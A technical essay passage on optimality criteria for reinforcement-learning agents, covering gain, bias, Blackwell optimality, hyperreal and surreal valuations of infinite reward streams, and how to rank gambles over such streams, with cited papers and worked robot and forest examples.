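For a stationary policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, two numbers are enough to apply the limit rule. A policy's gain is its long-run average reward per step. Its bias is the finite surplus it collects relative to that average. To find the bias, we subtract the gain from each reward and add up the results, using the Cesàro sum if the total keeps cycling. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give an expansion, first published by Blackwell in 1962, that links both numbers to discounted value:

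discounted value = gain/(1 − δ) + bias + terms that vanish as δ → 1

A robot that serves at once earns (2,0,2,0,...). Its gain is 1, its running surplus is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and its bias is 1/2. At δ = 0.99 its discounted value is 100.5025. The gain contributes 100 of this, the bias 0.5 and the remaining terms 0.0025. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) shows that, for every discount factor, the discounted value differs from gain/(1 − δ) by at most the gap between the policy's highest and lowest bias across states. For this robot the gap is 1, since its bias is 1/2 when charged and −1/2 when empty.

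Under limit-discounted utilitarianism, the policy with the higher gain is better, because the first term outweighs the rest as δ approaches 1. If the gains are equal, the policy with the higher bias is better, and if the biases are equal too, the policies tie. A difference in bias can be hard to see in the discounted values. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a state has a discounted value of about 100.5 at δ = 0.99, but choosing the better of two actions there adds only 0.02.

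Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, call a policy bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain from every state and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. In finite processes, this is equivalent to being optimal under limit-discounted utilitarianism and to being optimal under average overtaking, which compares averages of running totals over ever longer horizons. Researchers who study decision processes call limit-discounted utilitarianism "1-optimality" or "0-discount optimality".

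### Why average reward is not enough

An agent that compares only gains ignores any finite benefit or loss. Whether the robot's small job adds a million to its total reward or subtracts a million, the average reward afterwards is 1 per step, so the agent is indifferent about doing it. The problem is worse for tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if we model the end of a task as a state with zero reward forever, every policy that reaches it has a gain of 0. A robot that finishes its task perfectly then ranks the same as one that fails immediately.

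Average reward is a limit of discounting. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, shows that if we multiply a stream's discounted total by 1 − δ and let δ approach 1, we get its long-run average, provided that the average exists. At any fixed δ, the multiplication doesn't change the ranking, because it rescales every option equally. In the limit, however, it shrinks every finite difference to 0. The robot's two options differ by 1 − c, for example, and (1 − δ)(1 − c) tends to 0. To keep finite differences, an agent must compare the streams before rescaling them.

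Nakamura nevertheless defends the average as a standard for public policy, arguing that completeness and continuity are too important to give up. He replaces Strong Pareto with a weaker condition, which requires ranking one stream above another only when it is higher at every step by at least some fixed amount. This may be acceptable for a planner who compares permanent differences in living standards, but much less so for a machine, since many of its mistakes are large and happen only once.

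### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. This is stricter than bias optimality because terms that vanish as the discount factor approaches 1 can still break ties. Dewanto and Gallagher discuss a three-state process in which two policies each earn 2 in total before the process ends. Both therefore have the same gain and bias, but only one is Blackwell optimal. This happens, for example, if one policy earns 2 immediately and the other earns 1 now and 1 at the next step. With discount factor δ, the first is worth 2 and the second 1 + δ, which is lower for every δ below 1.

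The robot's choice shows how the criteria differ. The discounted value of serving at once minus that of doing the job first is

2/(1 + δ) − c

which tends to 1 − c. So the limit rule favours serving at once when c is below 1 and the job when c is above 1. At c = 1 they tie, but the discounted difference is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive for every δ below 1. Blackwell optimality therefore still requires the robot to serve at once.

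| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking and catching-up | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Average reward | tie | tie | tie |
| Limit-discounted utilitarianism | serve | tie | job |
| Blackwell optimality | serve | serve | job |

Blackwell optimality is stricter than bias optimality because it retains a slight impatience. It ranks streams by their discounted values for all δ close to 1, so it puts (1,0,0,...) above (0,1,0,...), which violates finite anonymity. A designer who wants to treat all times equally has no reason to require more than bias optimality. Such a designer can still use Blackwell optimality to break the remaining ties, because every Blackwell-optimal policy is also bias-optimal.

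Sometimes a designer wants this preference for speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to train language models to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. If a model earns a reward only for finishing with a correct answer, a discount factor close enough to 1 favours the policies most likely to succeed and, among those, the one with the shortest responses. A lower factor might favour a faster but less accurate policy.

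Blackwell proved that every process with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is optimal in this sense. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, outline the usual proof. At each discount factor δ, some stationary policy is optimal, and there are only finitely many candidates. Each candidate's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Two of these ratios are either identical or cross finitely often, so after the last crossing one policy is always at least as good as all the others.

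The same fact explains why limit-discounted utilitarianism can rank any two stationary policies in a finite process. The difference between their discounted values is also a ratio of polynomials, so as δ approaches 1 it tends to a finite number or to plus or minus infinity, instead of oscillating as it did for the factorial streams.

### How much freedom the axioms leave

Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, shows that equally reasonable rules have little room to recommend different policies from limit-discounted utilitarianism. He considers any transitive ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, finite anonymity, stationarity, additivity and the relaxed form of Brock's condition. If a stationary policy in a finite process is at least as good as every other stationary policy under such a ranking, it is also optimal among stationary policies under average overtaking,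 and so under limit-discounted utilitarianism.

So if c is 1.5, no rule that meets the five conditions can make serving at once optimal. Under such a rule, either the job is optimal or no policy is. Overtaking meets all five conditions and makes no policy optimal, so the conditions do not guarantee an optimal policy. To guarantee one, Jonsson adds the compensation principle. Any ranking that satisfies this principle, Strong Pareto and additivity must agree with average overtaking on every pair of streams that stationary policies generate.

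The theorem on the five conditions fails in processes with infinitely many states, and Jonsson could not determine whether it holds in finite ones when policies may change over time. He also assumes that the agent cares only about expected rewards. Under Strong Pareto, such an agent must prefer an even chance of 1 or 4 to a certain 2, because the gamble's expected reward is 2.5, although a cautious agent might reasonably choose the certain 2.

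### Is this all an agent needs in practice?

These results suggest that limit-discounted utilitarianism may be enough in practice. At any moment an agent has finitely many options, and arguably it and its surroundings can be in only finitely many states. If so, the rule ranks every pair of streams that the agent's stationary policies can produce, and streams like the factorial ones never arise. This argument also assumes that the reward for each state and action stays fixed and that the agent knows the process.

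Using the limit rule does not require assuming that the agent will follow a stationary policy. An agent with a clock could produce the factorial streams even in a process with a single state, by scheduling actions with rewards of −1, 0, r and 1. The limit rule would then leave two of the agent's policies unranked. But Yu and Heidt note that a bias-optimal policy is at least as good as every other policy, including those that change over time. The missing ranking therefore matters only if the agent cannot find an optimal policy and has to choose between two suboptimal ones.

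The assumption of finitely many states matters more. Pitera and Stettner report that with a countable infinity of states, Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist unless the process meets further conditions. In the forest example, suppose a planner can choose either the moderate plan or a destructive plan with n lean generations, for any n. Tracking the generations takes infinitely many states, because n has no upper limit. At every discount factor close to 1, some destructive plan scores about 0.30 on the scale where the moderate plan scores 0.25, so the moderate plan is never the best. Yet the moderate plan beats every destructive plan under limit-discounted utilitarianism, because each destructive plan has a fixed n and its score falls to 0 as δ approaches 1.

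A planner who instead computes the best plan for each discount factor δ and lets δ approach 1 postpones the harvest further and further. In the limit, every generation gets 0.1, which is worse than the moderate plan at every step.

A real machine has finite memory, and a limit on n restores the theorem, but the theorem may then apply only at very long horizons. If the lean period can last at most 1,000 generations, the moderate plan is best for every δ above about 0.9996, which is an effective horizon of roughly 2,600 generations. With a limit of a million generations, the horizon is about 2.6 million. The theorem is correct in both cases, but it is little help in deciding what to do over any period the planner can foresee.

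Even with finitely many states, the result depends on the agent being neutral about risk. Pitera and Stettner study agents that also care about how much their total reward varies. The best discounted policy for such an agent may change from step to step, so the argument from finitely many stationary policies no longer works. They report a weaker result for processes in which every state can lead directly to every other. If δ is close enough to 1, the action rule that is best at some given step maximises the risk-adjusted long-run average when the agent applies it at every step.

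The argument can also fail when rewards change over time. A regular cycle in the rewards causes no problem, because the designer can include the current phase in the state. But a machine that manages a forest may learn that the animals there suffer more than its designers assumed. The designer can treat this as uncertainty about a fixed reward and include the machine's current belief in the state. If each observation can double the odds of one hypothesis, the machine's confidence in it can go from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the process no longer has finitely many states.

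The assumption that the agent knows the process is the least realistic of the three. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) study agents that must identify an optimal policy from experience, whether the goal is gain, bias or Blackwell optimality. They construct learning methods whose probability of error shrinks to zero, but show that a learner can stop after finitely many steps and return an answer only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations, the standard conditions for optimality. If the robot must estimate c from noisy payments and the true value is exactly 1, two policies satisfy these equations, and no finite amount of data can rule out that c is slightly higher or lower.

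Gathering the data may also do permanent damage. Yu and Heidt give the example of a machine that descends a steep slope and cannot climb back. In a process like this, one lifetime of experience may not cover all the states that matter. The machine can find out what reward the valley offers only by descending, and then it can't leave if the reward is poor.

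## Hyperreal values for infinite sums

Overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism all compare two streams by their difference, without assigning a total to each stream. The hyperreal numbers make such totals possible. They extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so an infinite total grows when we add 1 to it and doubles when we double every reward.

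### Building the numbers

We build hyperreal numbers from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence (5, 5, 5, ...) stands for the ordinary number 5, and (1, 2, 3, ...) stands for an infinite number called ω. We add, multiply and divide sequences position by position, so ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, ...), 2ω is (2, 4, 6, ...) and 1/ω is (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...).

To compare two sequences, we look at the positions where one is larger. ω is larger than 5 from the sixth position on, and five exceptions shouldn't matter. The same holds for any other real number, so ω is infinite. But (1,0,1,0,...) is larger than (0,1,0,1,...) at the odd positions and smaller at the even ones, so we have to decide which positions count. An ultrafilter makes all these decisions at once, by labelling sets of positions as "large" under four rules:

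- A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets share also form a large set.

One hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a large set of positions, and the two are equal if their sequences agree on a large set. The rules guarantee that any two sequences are comparable, because exactly one of "greater", "equal" and "smaller" holds on a large set. They also guarantee transitivity, because if a is greater than b on one large set and b is greater than c on another, then a is greater than c wherever the two sets overlap, and the overlap is large.

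Many different ultrafilters satisfy these rules, and proving that any exists requires the axiom of choice. Ord notes that if we also assume the continuum hypothesis, a further principle of set theory, all of them produce number systems with the same structure. The choice of ultrafilter still matters, because (1,0,1,0,...) can stand for 1 in one system and for 0 in another.

### From streams to totals

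A stream can be valued by the hyperreal that its sequence of partial sums represents. The partial sums are (1,2,3,4,...) for the stream (1,1,1,...) and (1,4,5,6,...) for the stream (1,3,1,1,...), so the totals are ω and ω + 2. Bostrom shows that the more obvious method, treating the stream itself as a hyperreal, fails. These two streams differ at only one position, so they would represent the same hyperreal, and the extra 2 would not affect the value.

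Ord suggested this method to Bostrom in 2004, and Bostrom published it in 2011. Pivato developed it independently for economics in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (2008). He showed that it combines completeness, Strong Pareto and equal treatment of generations, and that it avoids both Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present and its opposite, a dictatorship of the future. Ord's September 2025 paper extends the method to integrals and to probability distributions with infinite averages.

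If a formula gives the partial sum at step T, we get the hyperreal total by putting ω in place of T.

| Stream | Partial sum at step T | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | T | ω |
| (2,2,2,...) | 2T | 2ω |
| (0,1,1,...) | T − 1 | ω − 1 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | T/2, rounded up | ω/2, rounded up |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | T/2, rounded down | ω/2, rounded down |
| 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, ... and 0 elsewhere | √T, rounded down | √ω, rounded down |
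| (1,2,4,8,...) | 2ᵀ − 1 | 2^ω − 1 |

The stream that pays only at square-numbered steps has an infinite total that is smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. For example, it is less than a millionth of ω, because √T is less than T/1,000,000 once T exceeds a trillion. Under average reward, this stream ties with (0,0,0,...), since both have a long-run average of 0. Dividing its hyperreal total by ω instead gives an average of about 1/√ω, which is infinitely small but above zero. Similarly, the average of (0,1,1,...) is 1 − 1/ω, just below the average of 1 for (1,1,1,...).

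The method also works when rewards grow too fast for their discounted sum to be finite. A reward that starts at 1 and grows by 2% per step has a hyperreal total of 50(1.02^ω − 1), and doubling every reward exactly doubles the total.

### Whether ω is odd or even

We saw that the charged robot leads the other battery robot by 1 if the set of odd steps is large, in which case ω behaves like an odd number. If the set of even steps is large, ω behaves like an even number and the robots tie. The ultrafilter also determines whether ω is a multiple of 3, which matters in an example from Bostrom. The partial sums of (1,−2,1,1,−2,1,...) are 1, −1 and 0, repeating forever, so the stream can be better than, worse than or as good as (0,0,0,...), depending on the ultrafilter.

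The choice of ultrafilter can determine whether a stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad. The partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, so the total is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter makes ω odd and −ω/2 if it makes ω even.

Ord describes three ways to treat such totals. The most cautious is to leave them undefined. The boldest is to adopt a single ultrafilter, which gives every stream a total, but nobody can fully specify the ultrafilter, so some totals are unknowable. Ord prefers a middle course, which is to accept a claim if it is true on every ultrafilter, reject it if it is false on every ultrafilter, and otherwise call it indeterminate. It is then indeterminate whether 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is positive, but adding 7 to one of its terms definitely raises the total by 7.

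Arntzenius (2014) objects that Bostrom's method depends on an arbitrary ultrafilter. Bostrom himself thinks that such arbitrariness is harmless in pure mathematics but may be undesirable in the foundations of a theory of value. He adds that a defender could call it a virtue, since our intuitions about these pairs are indeterminate too. That defence supports Ord's middle course but not the choice of a single ultrafilter, which yields a definite answer even for these pairs.

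The bold option also violates stationarity, which is a further problem for an agent. Suppose the set of odd steps counts as large, and the robot can either serve at once or first do the small job for 1. Serving at once is 1 ahead at odd steps and 1 behind at even steps, so the robot prefers it. If the robot will face the same choice one step later, after some other work, serving at once is ahead at even steps and behind at odd ones, so the robot plans to do the small job first. But if it restarts its count of steps when the time comes, it again prefers to serve at once.

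Like the hyperbolic discounter, this robot would pay a trader to change its plan and pay again to change it back. It can avoid this by always counting from one fixed date, but then its choice depends on whether that date was an odd or an even number of steps ago.

Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them make ω odd and half make it even, so 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... would be worth 1/4, and the charged robot would lead by 1/2. Both numbers match the Abel sums. Ord leaves the idea undeveloped because a suitable average is hard to define. An agent can already get these answers from limit-discounted utilitarianism, without an ultrafilter.

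### What every ultrafilter agrees on

On Ord's middle course, one stream is definitely better than another exactly when its partial sums are strictly greater from some step on, which is the "strictly greater" version of overtaking. If u is ahead of v at all but finitely many steps, the set of steps where u is ahead is large under every ultrafilter, so u has the higher total under all of them. If u fails to be ahead at infinitely many steps, the set of those steps is large under some ultrafilter, and under that one u does not have the higher total.

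In the "at least" version, the charged robot's total is at least as high as the other's on every ultrafilter and higher on some. An agent that treats this as enough for a preference ranks the two the same way overtaking does.

Catching-up also has a hyperreal counterpart. The stream (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) has a hyperreal total of 1 − 1/2^ω, and delaying it by one step lowers the total by another 1/2^ω. Overtaking ranks the delayed stream lower because of this infinitely small loss. Ord allows rounding such differences away. If the agent rounds every finite difference between two totals to the nearest real number, the comparisons that hold on every ultrafilter are exactly those of catching-up. This is because the rounded difference can be negative only if D(T), the lead at step T, keeps falling below some fixed negative number.

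The hyperreals do not add comparisons to the explicit ranking, and Ord says that overtaking is probably simpler for anyone who only wants to order streams. But the hyperreals also give magnitudes, so an agent can record that (2,2,2,...) is worth twice as much as (1,1,1,...), or that the moderate forest plan is worth 0.25ω while the plan that clears the forest is worth 86.9.

Magnitudes also let an agent weigh outcomes by their probabilities. In an example from Bostrom, one act is certain to yield a total of ω + 2. Another yields ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise, so its expected total is ω + 3(1 − p), which is better when p is below 1/3. But overtaking gives the same threshold if we apply it to the expected reward at each step, because the hyperreal expected total equals the total of the expected rewards when a gamble has finitely many outcomes with ordinary probabilities.

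This raises the objection that the method is "asymptotics in disguise", a roundabout way of describing how partial sums behave in the long run. Ord partly sympathises with this objection but replies that it applies equally to irrational numbers. We could avoid π by speaking only of the areas of polygons with more and more sides, but mathematics would be much clumsier. This is a good defence of writing ω − 1 or 2ω. The defence is weaker for the battery streams, because a program can calculate π to any precision, but no calculation can determine whether ω is odd.

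Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, gives another reason to take such totals seriously. He shows that any ranking that meets three conditions amounts to adding up differences in utility with a "hypersum". The ranking must be separable, meaning that values two options share don't affect how they compare; it must not depend on how we label the positions; and it must meet a weak continuity condition. Anyone who accepts these conditions is therefore implicitly ranking options by generalised totals.

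### Delays, units and second dimensions

When we delay a stream by one step, each partial sum loses its last reward. The stream's value therefore falls by the reward "at step ω", which is the hyperreal that the stream itself represents as a sequence. For (1,1,1,...) the loss is 1. For (2,0,2,0,...) it is 2 or 0, depending on the ultrafilter, whereas under the compensation principle it is the long-run average, 1.

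Delaying (1,2,3,...) by one step lowers its value by ω, an infinite amount. Ord accepts this as a consequence of Strong Pareto. The delayed stream, (0,1,2,...), equals the original with 1 subtracted at every step, so Strong Pareto requires that it count as worse. Delaying (1,2,4,...) by one step lowers its value by 2^(ω−1), about half of the total.

Ord admits that he has no principled reason for stopping the sum at ω instead of some other infinite number. He suggests that the choice may not matter, just as we could have picked any platinum rod to define the metre. But the choice affects how oscillating streams are ranked, whereas redefining the metre would never change which of two rods is longer. Stopping at 2ω uses only the partial sums at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The battery streams are always level at those steps, so they then tie on every ultrafilter.

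A sum up to any infinite stopping point also includes steps that an actual stream doesn't have. A sum up to ω, for example, includes steps numbered between ω/2 and ω, but every step of an actual stream has a finite number. Choosing a smaller infinite stopping point doesn't help, because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal.

A harder problem arises when value is spread over both time and space. Suppose infinitely many sites each earn 1 at every step. Each step is then worth ω, so ω steps should be worth ω². But the single stream (1, 3, 5, ...) also totals ω², because its partial sums are 1, 4, 9, .... The two futures get the same total, although the first earns an infinite amount at every step and the second only a finite amount.

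Ord suggests extending the sum over sites and steps together, by counting the first n sites over the first n steps. This also gives ω² for the infinitely many sites, and he concedes that in a natural sense the two futures should have equal value. An agent that applies Strong Pareto across time steps can't treat them as equal. It would have to decide whether to add up each step before comparing futures, and using hyperreals doesn't determine which to do.

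### Rewards that real numbers cannot represent

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and those rewards are normally real numbers. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-valued rewards do not suit some tasks. The real numbers are Archimedean, which means that if we keep adding a fixed positive amount, however small, we eventually pass any given number. Suppose a surgical robot could make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. If each mistake's penalty must exceed the previous one by at least some fixed positive amount, the penalties eventually exceed any finite penalty for the patient's death.

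Alexander answers the obvious reply, that death could be given a very large finite number, with an example in which an agent has a red button and a blue one. Every press of the red button earns 1. The blue button earns ω on each press whose number is a power of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and 0 on all others.

Suppose the designer replaces ω with a million. After the 1,048,576th press of the blue button, the next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away. Pressing red instead would earn 1,048,576 over those presses, so the agent should switch. With the original reward of ω, it should keep pressing blue forever.

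A designer could make the rewards grow with the waits, for instance by setting each reward to a million times the number of presses so far. Alexander replies that this builds the right answer into the rewards, which is possible only because the example is so simple. He also responds to the complaint that such tasks are contrived, arguing that a machine with general intelligence should at least be able to attempt them.

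The mathematical claim is correct, but it does not imply Alexander's much larger conclusion that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not produce general intelligence. A machine can attempt a task even if its training rewards don't measure exactly how good each outcome is. For example, if it earns a reward of 1 for each correct proof, it can learn to prove theorems about infinite numbers.

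The button example also needs infinitely many states, since the agent must count how many times it has pressed blue. A process with finitely many states and a fixed discount factor has only finitely many stationary policies, so a large enough finite reward gives the same best policy as an infinite one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) likewise notes that ordinary rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The finite reward needed depends on the environment, so infinite rewards remain useful to a designer who does not know where the machine will operate.

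It is less clear that anyone should want hyperreal totals. The economist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should have an upper limit. Otherwise, for any chance of success, however small, some prize would be good enough to make a person risk a long and happy life for it. Lehmann replies in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* that this argument doesn't rule out infinite utilities, because a long and happy life could itself have infinite utility, with nothing better available. This reply doesn't work for hyperreal totals of streams, because they have no maximum. A one-in-a-million chance of a stream worth 2,000,000ω has an expected total of 2ω, which is more than a guaranteed ω.

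Lehmann also compares infinite utilities in a way that ignores any difference that is infinitely small relative to the larger number. By that standard, ω − 1 ties with ω, so (0,1,1,...) is as good as (1,1,1,...). An agent that used this rule would ignore one-off losses, as it would under average reward.

### What a program can store

Alexander doubts that hyperreal rewards will ever be practical, because nobody can exhibit an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter has to classify every set of steps, and there are too many sets to list. Restricting it to sets that some program can describe doesn't help either. Suppose a program U could read the code for any such set and correctly report whether the set is large. We could then write a program for a set A that decides whether step n belongs to A by running U on A's own code for n units of time. It includes n only if U has answered "not large" by then.

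U is wrong about A whichever output it gives. If U outputs "large", A is empty and therefore not large. If U outputs "not large", A contains all but finitely many steps and is therefore large.

A robot with finitely many states and no randomness needs much less, because the streams from its stationary policies eventually repeat. The designer can declare that the set of even steps is large, that the set of multiples of 3 is large, and so on for every whole number. This determines the total of every such stream, but it leads to poor choices. The robot would do the small job first for any payment above 0. With a payment of 0.01, this leaves it 1.99 behind at every odd stopping time.

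Gain and bias serve the robot better and require storing only two numbers. The stream (0,1,1,...) has a gain of 1 and a bias of −1, and its hyperreal total is ω − 1. When a policy's expected rewards settle down, its total is its gain times ω plus its bias, to within an infinitesimal. When the rewards keep cycling, the bias is the average of the finite parts of the possible totals. The total of (1,0,1,0,...) is either ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, so its bias is 1/4, the average of 0 and 1/2.

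Gain and bias form an ordered tuple, a list of numbers that we compare by the first entry and then, if there is a tie, by the next. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that such tuples can represent an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence but not continuity. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which is better. Continuity means that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

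Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to repeated choice. For example, an agent might first maximise its chance of avoiding a disaster and consider reward only to break ties. It would then prefer a 99.9% chance of safety with a reward of 1 to a 99.8% chance with a reward of 1,000. They prove that in a finite process with discounting, such an agent has a stationary policy that is best from every starting state. They caution that tuples suit only goals that the designer would never trade off against each other, and such goals may be uncommon.

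Tuples are too coarse for some streams. Ord points out that they can't represent some infinite numbers between 0 and ω, such as √ω. A program can store more of these numbers if it works with formulas in ω.

| What the program stores | Example | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of real numbers | (1, −1) for ω − 1 | √ω, ω² |
| A series in whole powers of ω | 3ω² + 2ω − 5 + 1/ω | √ω, 2^ω |
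| A series that also allows fractional powers | ω^(1/2) + 3 | 2^ω |

Alexander considers series in whole powers, called formal Laurent series, and finds them fairly practical for simple environments. But like the real numbers, they can't express the totals of some streams. In the sequence ω, ω², ω³, ..., each number is infinitely larger than the one before, and the sequence eventually passes every number that such a series can express. It never passes 2^ω, the approximate total of a stream whose rewards double at each step, so these series can't express that total. In an online discussion of Ord's paper, one commenter suggested Hahn series, which allow fractional powers, as a more natural choice than the hyperreals.

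The surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s, include all of these and need no ultrafilter. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) explain how to build them in stages. Each number comes from two sets of earlier numbers and lies above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. If the first set contains only 0 and the second is empty, the number is 1. Putting 0, 1, 2, 3, ... in the first set and nothing in the second gives ω, and adding ω to the second set then gives ω − 1.

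Chen and Rubio prove that surreal utilities can represent an agent's preferences over finitely many gambles if the preferences meet suitable versions of the usual axioms. Alexander considers the surreals the most promising source of rewards for a general agent but hesitates to call them practical, because a program would need elaborate symbolic machinery to handle any but the simplest. The surreals are built in stages, and no single program could handle every stage, even if we kept only those that some program can describe.

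The surreals also supply numbers but no rule for assigning them to streams. If a stream's partial sums are T − 1, a program can store the total as ω − 1. For (1,0,1,0,...), it would still need a rule for whether to round ω/2 up.

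## Ranking gambles over infinite streams

An agent can rarely be sure which stream its action will produce, so it has to rank gambles over streams. A ranking of the streams alone is not enough for this. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, points out that if outcome 1 is better than outcome 2, and outcome 2 is better than outcome 3, the order does not tell an agent whether to prefer outcome 2 for certain or an even chance of the other two. Suppose a robot that is sure to earn (1,1,1,...) can instead take one of these gambles:

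- an even chance of (2,2,2,...) or (0,1,1,...)
- an even chance of (2,1,1,...) or (0,0,0,...)

Each gamble has one outcome better than (1,1,1,...) and one worse, so the order of the outcomes relative to that stream is the same. But the first gamble offers a chance to gain 1 at every step at the risk of losing 1 once, while the second offers a chance to gain 1 once at the risk of losing 1 at every step.

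Discounting, average reward and hyperreal values give each stream a number that the agent can multiply by a probability. Overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism only order the streams. Economists often use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to turn an order into numbers, by asking which gambles a person would accept. Bostrom objects that this is circular here, because the method requires the ranking of gambles that the agent lacks.

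### Averaging at each step

One solution is for the agent to calculate the expected reward at each step, then rank the resulting stream by whatever rule it uses when rewards are certain. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, attributes this stepwise method to Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham. It turns the robot's first gamble into (1, 1.5, 1.5, ...), which ranks above (1, 1, 1, ...), and the second into (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...), which ranks below (1, 1, 1, ...).

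The method also answers a question that Bostrom uses to show how little an order tells us. Consider three streams, from best to worst:

- (4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, ...)
- (1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, ...)
- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...)

Suppose an agent must choose between the middle stream and a gamble between the best and the worst. The best stream's lead over the middle one grows by 5 every three steps, but the middle stream's lead over the worst grows with the square of the number of steps. If the worst stream has any chance at all, the gamble's expected total eventually falls below the middle stream's total and stays there, so the agent should keep the middle stream even if the gamble offers a 99.9% chance of the best one.

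Standard decision processes use the stepwise method from the start. To evaluate a policy, Jonsson multiplies the transition probabilities to find the chance of being in each state at each step, then averages the rewards over the states. If the battery robot starts charged and its recharging fails one time in ten, its expected rewards are (1, 0, 0.9, 0.09, 0.819, ...). The robot never earns 0.9 in a step, but Jonsson compares this stream of expected rewards with others under overtaking, average reward or limit-discounted utilitarianism.

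The best argument for the method is that it agrees with ordinary expected value over any fixed period, since the expected total after T steps is the sum of the first T expected rewards.

### A project that is certain to end badly

Wilkinson objects to the stepwise method with a case he calls Egregious Energy. A society can exploit a new energy source that brings great benefits for an unknown length of time, and then pollution that does harm forever. In a version with simpler numbers, the project has probability 1/2ⁿ of lasting n steps. It yields 2ᵗ at each step t up to n, and −1 at every later step.

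| n | Probability | Stream | Step at which the total is back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | (2, −1, −1, −1, ...) | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | (2, 4, −1, −1, ...) | 8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | (2, 4, 8, −1, ...) | 17 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | (2, 4, ..., 1,024, −1, ...) | 2,056 |

After the step in the last column, the total falls without limit. Every possible outcome of accepting is therefore infinitely worse than (0,0,0,...), the stream the society gets by declining.

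The chance that the project is still paying at step t is 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected reward at that step is

2ᵗ × 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ − (1 − 1/2ᵗ⁻¹) = 1 + 1/2ᵗ⁻¹

The stream of expected rewards is (2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, ...). Under the stepwise method, the project is better than declining, and even better than a guaranteed stream of (1, 1, 1, ...).

This could not happen with finitely many outcomes. Each outcome falls behind for good at some step, and after the last of those steps the average would be behind too. Here there is no last step, because the loss comes later for larger n. Meacham restricts his version of the method to finitely many states, which excludes this case.

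Wilkinson holds that if every possible outcome of one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, the first gamble must be better. He argues that a decision theory should help us get what we care about, that we care about how things turn out, and that the value of gambles should depend on the value of their outcomes. In the example above, (2, −1, −1, −1, −1, ...) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, −1, −1, ...) under any rule that ranks streams by their totals when they differ at only finitely many steps. If we replace every outcome of the project with an equally good stream of the second kind, no step has a positive expected reward, and the stepwise method switches to rejecting the project even though no outcome has become better or worse.

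A defender can reply that the project has a positive expected total at every stopping time fixed in advance, for example about 1,002 after 1,000 steps. But the chance that the total is above zero by then is only 1 in 256, and after a million steps it is 1 in 262,144. The expected total stays high because the positive outcomes get larger as they get rarer. An agent that relies on this expected total is also easy to exploit. A trader can sell it the project, reveal n, and then charge it again to cancel, because the agent now prefers (0,0,0,...) whatever n is.

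The reply is stronger if the steps stand for different people, because the project then improves every person's prospects. Wilkinson grants that some readers may find it harder to reject a gamble that is better for everyone than to accept one that is sure to turn out worse. If the steps are a single agent's rewards, rejecting the gamble gives no separate person grounds for complaint, so the case for judging by outcomes is much stronger.

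### How far a cap on rewards helps

If no reward can exceed 1,000, the stepwise method rejects the project in the table. The chance of a late reward keeps halving while the reward stays at 1,000, so the expected reward turns negative at step 11 and approaches −1. More generally, if rewards have an upper limit and every outcome has a negative long-run average, the expected rewards also have a negative long-run average.

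Capping rewards does not help when the losses per step shrink toward zero. In Wilkinson's original case, no reward is above 2 or below −1/2. The steps are grouped into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each n, there is a probability of 1/2ⁿ that the project pays nothing before the nth block, 2 at each step of that block, and then a total of −1 over each later block, spread evenly. In every outcome the running total still falls without limit, but so slowly that the long-run average reward is 0. The expected reward per step is 1 in the first block, 1/4 in the second and 1/16 in the third, and it is positive in every block.

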